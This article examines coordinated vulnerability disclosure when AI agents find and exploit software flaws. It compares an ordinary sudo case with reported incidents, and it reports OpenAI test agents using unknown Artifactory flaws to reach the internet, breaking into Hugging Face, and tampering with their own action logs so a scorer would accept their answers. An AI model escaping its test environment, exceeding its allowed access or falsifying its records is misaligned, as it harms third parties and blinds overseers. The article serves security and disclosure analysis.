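# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure when an AI system finds and first exploits the bug

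## How disclosure works and what an AI finder changes

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and agreeing with them on when to make it public. The aim is to have a fix ready before attackers learn of the flaw. Its customs developed around human researchers, who find flaws slowly and report them to software makers. In 2026, AI agents (AI models that run tools and take many steps on their own towards a goal) began to find unknown flaws in large numbers. In several cases, an agent used such a flaw to break into a real system before any person knew the flaw existed.

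It is easier to see what an AI finder changes by comparing it with an ordinary case. A 2025 flaw in the program sudo is a good example because the researcher, the maker and a distributor all left dated records.

### An ordinary flaw

Sudo is a small Linux program that lets an administrator allow ordinary users to run chosen commands with full powers. A change in version 1.9.14, from June 2023, let any user of a machine take complete control of it, even one with no right to run sudo. Rich Mirch of the security firm Stratascale was the *finder*, the person, organisation or AI system that first identifies a flaw, and also the *reporter*, who tells the maker about it. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the vulnerability coordinators at Carnegie Mellon University, lists these as separate roles, though one party can hold both. The distinction seldom matters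 for human researchers, but it matters for AI because an agent can find a flaw while some person or company has to answer for the report.

Mirch (2025), in *Vulnerability advisory*, logged each step that followed. The report went to the *maker*, Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, on 1 April 2025. Miller acknowledged it two days later, after a reminder. This was within the two to three business days that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies suggest in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Mirch had also found a second flaw in sudo, and Miller proposed a patch for that one by 6 April. The patch for the first flaw came on 9 June, after four more reminders. Mirch tested it the next day and proposed a date for going public.

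Until that date the flaw was under *embargo*, the agreed period when everyone involved keeps a reported flaw secret. It was also a *zero-day*, a flaw that someone knows of or uses before the product's maker knows of it or has a fix. The embargo ran for 90 days from the first report, a common limit in disclosure policies.

Many cases also involve a *coordinator*, a third party that passes information between finder and maker, though Mirch and Miller did not use one. A coordinator is useful when a maker does not answer or when many makers share the same flaw, and CISA offers this service. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the makers and the reporter, so that no customers learn of a flaw before their own supplier has something to offer them.

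In the first week Mirch also asked for a CVE number. A *CVE record* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public entry that identifies one flaw by a unique number, so that a researcher, a software company and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. Only a *CNA* (CVE Numbering Authority) may assign the numbers and write the records. The CNA is often the software's maker, but for sudo it was MITRE, the non-profit corporation that runs the CVE programme with CISA's sponsorship. MITRE reserved CVE-2025-32463 in April and left the entry empty until the embargo ended.

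Most people get sudo from a *distributor*, a company or project that packages other people's software into a complete operating system, rather than from Miller's website. According to Mirch's log, the patch went to the Linux distributors' shared mailing list on 23 June, one week before publication. CISA and its partners warn that a leak becomes more likely as more people take part in an embargo, which is a reason to tell distributors late.

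In *CVE-2025-32463*, published on 30 June, Miller (2025) announced the sudo flaw, listed the affected versions and the corrected version, 1.9.17p1, and thanked Mirch for the report. The same day, MITRE published the record and Mirch published the advisory, which contained working demonstration code. From then on the flaw was a *known flaw*, or n-day, meaning it was public but still unpatched on some systems.

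The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and users having it installed. The comments on a Red Hat bug tracker page, *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025), show part of it. On 3 July a user asked for a corrected package for Fedora, a Linux system whose current versions all had the flaw. The next day another user reported that public attack code worked on Fedora 41. On 7 July a third explained that the new version of sudo fixed both of Mirch's flaws, which the release notes had not made clear. Red Hat issued its correction for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 on 22 July, 22 days after the flaw became public. The *defenders*, the people who run the affected machines, then had to install it.

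Some did not do so in time. On 29 September CISA (2025) added the sudo flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, the *KEV catalog*, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. SecurityWeek had seen no earlier report of attacks with it, and noted that US federal agencies now had three weeks to deal with it. Somebody had become the *first exploiter*, the first to use the flaw against a real system, and the earliest public sign of this was the CISA listing, 91 days after disclosure. Another flaw that CISA added the same day had a CVE number from 2021, so a known flaw can stay useful to attackers for much longer than three months.

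CISA also attaches a short assessment to CVE records under a scheme called *SSVC* (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). It records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), the record for the sudo flaw, CISA's values are "active", "no" and "total". Defenders with thousands of open flaws use such values to decide what to patch first. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, a binding directive of June 2026, now requires US federal agencies to consider automation and impact, along with KEV status and whether the machine faces the internet, when determining how fast they must act.

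### What the practice takes for granted

The sudo case went tolerably well, and it did so because several things were true that nobody had to check.

Few people used to find vulnerabilities. The mistake in sudo's code went unreported for nearly two years, and one maintainer could deal with one researcher by correspondence. It is uncertain how far this still holds, but it holds less every month. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. A plugin is probably a much easier target than sudo, and a single success doesn't show how many beginners try and fail. Still, the reporter found a real flaw without the skill that used to limit the number of reports.

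Mirch could also choose what to do with the flaw. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires US agencies to have disclosure policies, notes that anyone who knows about a flaw can publish it at any time, with or without notice. Disclosure policies therefore work by persuasion. Makers offer credit, sometimes money, and "safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Under the rules, researchers typically must go no further into a system than is needed to confirm the flaw, and must leave the data alone. This assumes a researcher who has read the policy, cares about the offer and decides before acting. When an AI agent takes the decisive step by itself, the persuasion can reach it only through whoever trained and instructed it.

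An AI finder also changes what the reporter knows. Mirch could tell the maker which versions of sudo the tests had covered and on which systems the attack had worked. Makers rely on this knowledge and rarely ask whether reporters might be mistaken about their own actions. An organisation that runs an agent for days may have only logs, which someone has to read. Even when people use AI to hunt for bugs deliberately, they don't automatically understand what it finds. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) exempts AI findings that no human has reviewed from its new deadlines, which implies that such findings are now being reported.

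The last assumption behind a 90-day embargo is that nobody else is likely to find the flaw within those 90 days. *Rediscovery*, the independent discovery of the same flaw by someone else, was always possible, and CISA and its partners cite it as a reason long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common among the flaws its models find, reasoning that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company gives no figure, but it was sure enough to cut its own standard embargo to 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, for reports from January 2027.

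People who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. Anthropic keeps the existing practice but speeds it up, using AI to help write the fixes. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) drew attention to Melissa Hathaway's more drastic call for a coordinated national and international effort by governments, infrastructure operators, emergency response organisations and software companies. The disagreement is partly about which bottleneck matters most. Faster reports and fixes would have shortened the 90 days before Miller's announcement but done little for the machines that were still open to attack in September.

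### Three ways an AI agent comes to hold a flaw

"AI found a bug" can describe very different events, and the assumptions fail differently in each.

In the first case, an agent hunts for bugs with permission. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, used the model GPT‑5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. This is the closest to the sudo case, because people decided to look, set the limits and were there to make the report. People still make the choices, and they still know what the agent found if someone checks its output. The difficulties are with numbers and secrecy. Another security company, Wiz, found the same flaw independently, so at least two parties outside the PHP project knew about it before the fix came out. If one of them had been hostile, the embargo would have helped the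 attacker.

In the second situation, an agent exploits a real system during a test without its operator (the organisation running it) intending this. The operator may not know of the exploit for some time. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, had used a previously unknown flaw in the software repository tool Artifactory to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it could have responded sooner to early signals, and that Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

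The roles are also harder to separate. Mirch found and reported a flaw and had harmed nobody. An operator in this second situation has to report a flaw that its own agent was the first to exploit, and there may be a victim, the owner of the system, who has no part in the ordinary process between finder and maker. Safe harbor is also a poor fit, because makers extend it to people who tried to follow the rules, and an operator that did not know its agent was inside someone's network was not trying to follow that network's rules or to break them. The operator has more to lose from a full report than a researcher does, and it holds most of the evidence.

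In the third situation, attackers run the agent. A criminal group might point one at a company's mail server and have it use whatever flaw it finds. Attackers have always kept zero-days to themselves, so this is not a new kind of attack. Nobody reports the flaw or agrees to an embargo, so the maker learns of it when a defender notices the attack, and by then people are already being harmed during the patch gap. AI could change the pace and number of such attacks. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that the time from discovery to active exploitation is shrinking from weeks to days or hours. This is a judgement by agencies that see a good deal of secret evidence, but they gave no measurement to support it.

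When an agent enters a system, the system's owner may at first be unable to tell an accident in a laboratory's test from a criminal attack, because both can leave identical traces on the machine. The two differ in the operator's intention and authority, and the operator holds that information. People also disagree about whether such an accident means the bug has been *exploited in the wild*, that is, used against real systems outside authorised testing.

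### The decisions that follow

When an AI system finds the bug, disclosure still follows the usual steps, but it raises new questions near the start, where Mirch and Miller had nothing to decide. Their order matters because each answer affects the next.

1. The operator, or the victim if the operator is hostile or unknown, establishes what the agent did: which flaw it used, on which systems, and whether the flaw was new.
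2. Someone checks that the flaw is real and reports it to the maker. With agents producing reports in bulk, the checking can take more work than the finding.
3. The parties judge whether the agent's use counts as exploitation. A yes can put the flaw in the KEV catalog, and under Anthropic's policy it cuts the embargo to seven days.
4. The operator and the maker notify those with a right to know, above all the authorities and the owners of systems that the agent entered.
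5. Finder and maker set the embargo, now with a guess at how soon somebody else's model will find the same flaw.
6. The maker and the distributors release the fix, and try to get it onto machines before attackers can work backwards from it.
7. The CNA writes the CVE record, and has to settle how to describe a finder that is not a person and a first use that nobody intended.
8. Defenders decide what to patch first, relying on what everyone before them chose to write down.

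## Establishing what the agent found and used

An operator whose agent has entered a real system has to establish five things afterwards, often from records not kept for that purpose: whether the flaw was previously unknown, whether an agent found it, whether the agent used it, whose system it was, and when it happened. When Rich Mirch reported a flaw to the maintainer of sudo, nobody had to ask who had found it or whether someone had already used it to break into a machine.

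An error about any of these facts leads to the wrong response. If the flaw was already public, the software's maker needs no report, but the owner of the machine needs a patch. If the agent never used the flaw on a real system, an ordinary embargo can last its full term. If a person found the flaw and a model only wrote the attack code, the case is weak evidence that other people's models will soon find it too. A mistake about ownership sends the warning to the wrong company. Defenders need the date of first use to know how far back to search their logs.

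### What each kind of evidence can settle

The usual evidence that a flaw was unknown is a search that finds no advisory, CVE record, fix in the source code, or discussion on the project's bug tracker. Such a search can miss a fix that the maker included in a newer version without announcing it, in which case the operator's problem is outdated software. It can also miss an earlier report by another finder that is still under embargo. The maker can rule out both possibilities, so its confirmation is stronger evidence than any search. The maker cannot rule out that a criminal group has kept the flaw secret, so in practice "unknown" means unknown to the maker and the public.

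The best evidence of who found a flaw is the agent's transcript, which records its instructions, its written reasoning and the commands it ran. A transcript can show the search that led to the discovery, but the agent may be able to change it. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two organisations found the agents had put a large effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their answers. Investigators therefore have to compare transcripts with records that the agent could not alter.

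Agents can also pass discoveries to each other. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent whose transcript shows it using a flaw may therefore have read about the flaw rather than found it. The maker has the same bug to fix either way, but someone counting discoveries could mistake one discovery and several hundred uses for several hundred discoveries.

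Logs from the affected machine are better evidence of use, time and place. They record accounts and network addresses, which don't always identify anyone. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the software they broke into, so the account name alone could not distinguish one agent from another. Logs also go back only as far as someone kept them. The date of the "first known" use is therefore the latest possible date of the first use, and any delay counted from it is a minimum.

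Investigators can run recovered exploit code, the program that carries out the attack, against isolated copies of the software to confirm that the flaw is real and find out which versions have it. But the code alone doesn't prove that anyone used it, and it is poor evidence of who discovered the flaw.

### The Artifactory flaws at OpenAI

JFrog's Artifactory stores and distributes the software packages that programmers build with. OpenAI ran its own copy inside its research environment so that agents under test could fetch packages without contacting the internet directly. OpenAI described what the agents did with it and when in a technical report published on 26 August 2026.

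By 26 May, agents had used an Artifactory flaw to reach the internet. On 26 June, in a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, agents used a different flaw, which OpenAI calls novel, to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The alert may have seemed harmless to them because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

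The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their activity made Artifactory unavailable, and on 5 July responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI took the installation offline that day. On 6 July it put a rebuilt one into service and reported the flaw to JFrog, and on 7 July it resumed the tests.

On 8 July agents were back on the internet through another Artifactory flaw, which OpenAI describes as separate and previously unknown. On 9 July agents began using yet another Artifactory flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-66384, against OpenAI's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Although these events overlap in time, OpenAI states that the activity involving CVE-2026-66384 did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

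| Flaw | First known use | Unknown before then? | Report to the maker, in OpenAI's timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory: internet access | 26 May | Not stated in the account of May | No date |
| Artifactory: administrator rights | 26 June | Yes | 6 July |
| Artifactory: internet access after the rebuild | 8 July | Yes | No date |
| Artifactory: CVE-2026-66384 | 9 July | Yes | No date |
| Artifactory: running the agents' own code | 13 July | Yes | No date |
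| Linux kernel: CVE-2026-53362 | 19 July | No, already public | None needed |

Only the June flaw has a complete set of dates. OpenAI reported it 10 days after the first known use. JFrog announced a fix on 27 July, 21 days after the report and 31 days after the first known use. The sudo flaw took 90 days from report to publication, so JFrog was quick by comparison. The delay peculiar to this case came before the report, while agents were using a flaw that no person had yet recognised.

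JFrog writes in its announcement, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), that OpenAI disclosed the flaws "immediately". For the June flaw, that is fair if we count from 5 July, when responders found the takeover, because the report went out the next day. It is not fair if we count from 26 June, or even from the alert on 27 June. An operator can only report what it knows, so a rule about prompt reporting more or less has to count from awareness, but such a rule rewards an operator for not looking. Counting from first use avoids this problem and also measures how long other Artifactory customers were open to the same attack without anyone being able to warn them.

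A later claim by JFrog is harder to accept. It wrote in a 5 August update that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but did not identify the event. If JFrog counted from 26 June, it had not yet received the report two days later. If it counted from 5 July, OpenAI had its rebuilt Artifactory two days later, but agents were about to use further unknown flaws in it. The claim could hold if JFrog counted from the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests, and gave OpenAI patches before releasing them to everyone else. This is possible, since OpenAI writes that it helped JFrog validate patches, but it is a guess.

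#### The flaw used in May

OpenAI writes that it disclosed to JFrog the vulnerabilities its report describes, which should include the flaw agents used on 26 May. It gives no date for telling JFrog about this flaw, either in its account of the events in May or in the table of key events at the end of the report. The entry for 6 July covers only the vulnerability from June. If OpenAI disclosed both that day, the delay for the May flaw was 41 days. If it disclosed the May flaw only after the alert of 19 July, the delay was at least 54 days.

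An internal team at OpenAI had noticed a symptom much earlier, around 26 May, when it saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. This alone did not show that another company's product had a flaw, and there was another possible explanation, because other agents reached the internet on the same day through a separate web service that OpenAI provided. Still, this was the earliest point at which a closer look at the logs might have led to a report.

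Dates of first use are less certain than they look in a table. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* compares two press accounts of OpenAI's August talk. SC Media placed the takeover of Artifactory between 4 and 6 July, while The Register dated the exploit to 26 June. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks after the talk, supports 26 June. The July dates match the outage and the clean-up, so SC Media may have given the date when the compromise was discovered. Using the July dates would put the interval from first use to report at two days or less.

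#### Connecting the agents to Hugging Face

No one could establish from OpenAI's records whose systems the agents had entered until someone compared them with the victim's records. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. It therefore had good evidence that an AI was responsible before it had evidence of whose AI it was. Hugging Face treated the matter as a crime, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

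The alert on 19 July concerned Artifactory and did not point to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own incident. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Three independent matches make a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began and eight days after it ended.

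The affected systems belonged to several parties. The Artifactory flaws are in JFrog's product, but the agents first used them on OpenAI's own server, so OpenAI was both operator and victim. The agents then entered Hugging Face's production systems, partly through weaknesses in Hugging Face's own infrastructure. An agent also broke into an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not affected, so the party to warn was the customer. The outside storage account belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI does not name, and agents got into it with a login that was already exposed on the internet. That intrusion needed no software flaw, so there was nothing to report to a software maker.

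OpenAI's statement of 21 July disclosed the incident without naming the product. JFrog named Artifactory on 27 July, when it announced the fix, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first named it on 28 July. For about six days, the public knew that an unknown flaw had helped OpenAI's agents to reach the internet but had no official word on whose software it was in. Withholding the product's name can keep an embargo in place after an incident is disclosed, although the disclosure still gives attackers a hint about where to look.

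#### How many flaws, and how many of them new

OpenAI's account describes five uses of Artifactory flaws and calls four of the flaws new. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the fixed version. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* says JFrog counted nine, but JFrog's announcement doesn't give a number.

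These totals don't necessarily conflict, because they count different things. One attack may combine several flaws, each with its own CVE record. After the incident, OpenAI also used its models to search for weaknesses in important infrastructure, and some of the credited flaws may have come from that work. If so, agents found those flaws but never used them in an attack. A credit in the release notes is good evidence that OpenAI reported a flaw, but it isn't evidence that its agents had exploited it.

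CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), does not belong in any of these counts. It was already public when agents used it on 19 July to take control of one of OpenAI's machines, and they started from an exploit that somebody else had published. In the logs, this looks much like the use of a zero-day, since in both cases an agent gains rights it should not have. For disclosure, the difference is that the agents did not find the flaw and the kernel's developers already knew about it. The remaining problem was that OpenAI had not yet patched its own machine.

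Even so, the evidence that AI found the Artifactory flaws is strong. People had set the agents a test in which Artifactory was only part of the environment, so it is hard to see how a person could have accidentally steered them towards unknown flaws in it. JFrog, which had its own reasons to check, accepted that OpenAI's models had found the flaws. The outside review by METR and Redwood is less complete, because OpenAI asked them to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from that week. The account of May and June therefore relies on OpenAI's investigation and on outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, that OpenAI engaged to validate the main findings.

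### When attackers run the agent

Evidence of an attack has to come from the traces the attacker leaves behind, because attackers do not publish timelines. In one 2026 case, those traces formed a nearly complete record.

On 10 September, Amazon's threat intelligence team found a server on the open internet that required no login. It belonged to someone using Cairn, a free framework that runs AI agents as automated penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own defences. Anyone could read the server's full history of prompts and output, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). The campaign began on 8 September, lasted about 48 hours and targeted universities in East Asia. The operator gave the agents a list of servers and one goal, to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on them.

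Most of the agents' attempts failed. They spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server. A third server ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool that research teams use to label medical scans. The agents found a flaw there that lets someone without an account write files to the server.

The 11 minutes reported in many headlines is accurate only for the time from mapping the application to writing files on the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Full control came in a separate session. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, corrects a Dark Reading headline that had the agents gaining full control within the 11 minutes. The figure also leaves out the many hours the same agents spent elsewhere without success. It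 is an impressive time for finding an unknown flaw in one fairly obscure program, but it isn't an average, and it is a poor basis for estimating how quickly an agent would find a flaw in software that experts have examined for years.

The case is valuable because Amazon could read the agents' instructions. The operator chose the targets and the goal, and the agents chose the methods. The history shows the agents exploring the application, testing a part of it and then succeeding. If a person had already known of the flaw and passed it on, the prompts should contain some trace of it. This is direct evidence that the agents discovered the flaw, and it would be even if they had written no new code.

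Amazon was more careful about whether the flaw was new. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, quotes Amazon as having "high confidence" that it was, because the company found no fix, issue, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. A search that finds nothing can't prove that a flaw is new, but the maintainers strengthened the case by confirming and fixing it. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the operator is linked to China. It relies on prompts in Simplified Chinese, a clock set to China Standard Time and the choice of targets, and the first two are easy to fake.

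There may also be a second victim. In a later session the operator gave the agents a connection into another university's network, which ran the same software. Greig writes that the attacker used the flaw to breach this university too, while The Hacker News reports that Amazon believes so but has not confirmed it. The more cautious account seems better to follow, since the connection could have come from something other than the flaw, such as a stolen password.

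Amazon contacted the maintainers at some point after finding the server, and they merged a fix into the public source code on 19 October, 39 days after the discovery. Amazon published its report on 20 November without naming the product. The maintainers identified it as MONAI Label in an advisory the same week, and the flaw received the number CVE-2026-133968. As of 21 November there was still no fixed version to install; the newest release dated from 2024. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 23 November.

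### When only the code remains

Google had much less evidence in a case it made public on 11 May 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups were planning a mass attack, and Google obtained a script they had prepared. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Google did not name the tool or the criminals, so its account is difficult for outsiders to check.

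Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to support both "the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, though it does not think they used its own model, Gemini. Its published reasons begin with the script's many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and textbook layout. The script also contained a severity score that the model had apparently made up, since official scores come from people who have assessed the flaw and nobody had yet assessed this one.

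These are good reasons to think that a model wrote the script, but poor reasons to think that a model found the flaw. If a criminal had found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit, the script would have the same comments and layout, and quite possibly the same made-up score. The evidence is about equally likely whether a person or a model found the flaw, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of which one did.

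Google's other argument does bear on how the flaw was discovered. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Traditional automated bug-hunting tools are bad at noticing such flaws, because the program doesn't crash and each part of it looks correct, while language models are comparatively good at it. This is evidence that the criminals didn't find the flaw with an older scanning tool, but it is much weaker evidence that a person didn't find it, since skilled human reviewers also read code for mistaken assumptions. Google may well have evidence that it did not publish, and its analysts see far more criminal activity than outsiders do. But based on the published reasons alone, it is very likely that AI wrote the script and no more than plausible that AI found the flaw.

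The summary of Google's report refers only to an exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI, and the stronger claim about discovery appears only in the body. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls the case the first confirmed one of its kind, which is defensible for building an exploit. The MONAI Label case is much better evidence for discovery, because Amazon had the prompts and the sequence of attempts.

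It is also uncertain whether anyone had exploited the bug. Google writes that it had identified a criminal "using" the exploit, but then writes that its discovery of the plan may have prevented the exploit from being used. SiliconANGLE adds that mistakes in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the exploit's use. Most likely, the criminals had a working method but had not yet used it successfully against a real victim. The absence of known victims is only weak evidence for this, because the product's users have no name to search for.

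This uncertainty did not delay the fix. Google told the maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. To repair a product, its maker needs to know that the flaw is real, which versions have it and whether an attack is likely to be under way. Working out who or what found the flaw can wait, provided that somebody keeps the necessary transcripts, logs and code.

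## Checking and reporting AI-found bugs

Most AI-found flaws come from deliberate searches that don't involve breaking into any system. A model's raw output rarely contains everything a maintainer (the person who looks after the code) needs to fix the flaw, so someone has to turn it into a report the maintainer can act on.

The curl project has left an unusually complete record of checking AI-found bugs. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other products. On 5 November 2026, OSS Scanner sent the project an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities. curl had just joined this Anthropic service, which searches important open-source projects for flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and still a lead developer, published the team's verdicts: five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs,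 three findings that were not bugs, and one that was completely wrong.

### From raw output to a usable report

Checking starts with reproducing the flaw. A *reproducer* is a script or small program that triggers the flaw so that the maintainer can see it. When reporters skip this step, maintainers receive convincing descriptions of flaws that do not exist. The effect was visible at curl, where, according to Stenberg, the share of reports the team could confirm fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. Models have since become much better at writing reproducers. This used to be a difficult part of a researcher's work, but Stenberg now says it takes a prompt or two.

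Even a working reproducer only proves that the program misbehaves. Somebody has to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from the misbehaviour, and models still do this badly. They tend to call an ordinary bug a vulnerability, or to rate a minor vulnerability as a serious one, and the error shows up when the maintainer lowers the rating. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the findings in the November email, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is that curl had become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, but other projects see the same pattern. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

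Maintainers may have a reason to prefer low severity ratings, which make a bug less urgent. They also know things that the code doesn't show. For example, curl's disclosure policy excludes small memory leaks and most crashes that a malicious server can cause, because applications have to handle such problems anyway. A model that hasn't read the policy will probably keep reporting these bugs.

A search that runs for months across many projects also finds the same bug more than once. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026). A report can also arrive after the bug has been fixed. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and late reports will become more common the longer findings wait to be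 checked.

A person who understands the finding should then review it, because otherwise the model's errors can reach the maintainer in a well-written report. The completely wrong finding in curl's email had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg wants reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it does. Reporters who can't do this don't yet understand the flaw. This test takes little effort and also saves maintainers some reading, because AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves.

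Many of the findings came with a proposed patch. Some patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a developer had to work through the long report and write the fix. A patch can also fix the reported bug but miss a similar mistake next to it. The curl team hears about these omissions soon after each release, when other researchers use their models to check the new fixes. Stenberg still asks reporters for patches, because a patch that is 80% right saves the team time.

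The pace of reporting matters because finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has. Dahlman (2026) made this point in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on a security mailing list in April, and added that language models have become better at writing working code than secure code. A sender who reports bugs faster than the maintainers can fix them creates a growing backlog. Stenberg released the 45 findings to the team over several days so that they would be easier to handle, and 11 of the bugs were still open when he wrote about them.

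Reporters should also say that they used AI. curl once added a question about this to its submission form, but LWN, a Linux news site, reports that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use. An admission probably made maintainers more suspicious, which gave reporters a reason not to be honest. By autumn 2026, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received, so knowing that a reporter used AI no longer helps maintainers tell good reports from bad ones. It would help them more to know who checked the finding and how.

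### The rules AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets rules for most of these steps. A human security researcher generally reviews and confirms a finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI discovery. If its tools produce a candidate patch, it includes the patch, states where it came from and offers to help finish it. Before sending many findings to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

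OpenAI's public commitments are vaguer than Anthropic's. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which announced OpenAI's policy on flaws in other people's software, commits the company to validating and prioritising findings, cooperating with makers and working with "high scale and low friction". It contains no promise that a person will check each finding, no limit on volume and no commitment to supply a patch. OpenAI allows more time, since it sets no default deadline. That helps a maintainer who has a few difficult flaws to fix, but one with hundreds of findings to sort would gain more from Anthropic's rules on review and pace.

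However, Anthropic's practice is looser than its policy might suggest. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported by 2 November (63%) went to maintainers without a check by any of the six outside security firms it has engaged. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. This doesn't necessarily break its rule, which applies only "generally", because some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed others.

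### What the bug-hunting programmes have found

A headline about "AI-found vulnerabilities" can refer to flaws that a model suspects, or to flaws that have been confirmed, reported or fixed. Anthropic publishes separate numbers for these categories in its search of open-source software. The search is part of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for security work.

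| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside firm has examined the finding |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real, including duplicates and bugs the maintainer won't fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has replied |
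| Patched | 629 | A fix exists, though users may not have installed it |

Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the findings Anthropic reported to them, or less than 2% of the candidates. The share should rise, because fixes take time; there were 421 when Garrity checked, nearly five months after Glasswing began in April. Anthropic also has a backlog. The outside firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has passed on after their review. Some of these will be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that limited capacity is delaying reports of real flaws.

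The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a finding as real even if it lies outside the project's *threat model*, its own account of which attacks its software should withstand. By a similarly generous standard, 41 of the 45 curl findings (91%) were real, but only five were vulnerabilities. So a model can be right about nearly every bug and still find few vulnerabilities. curl is also unusually well tested, and findings in other projects are probably vulnerabilities more often.

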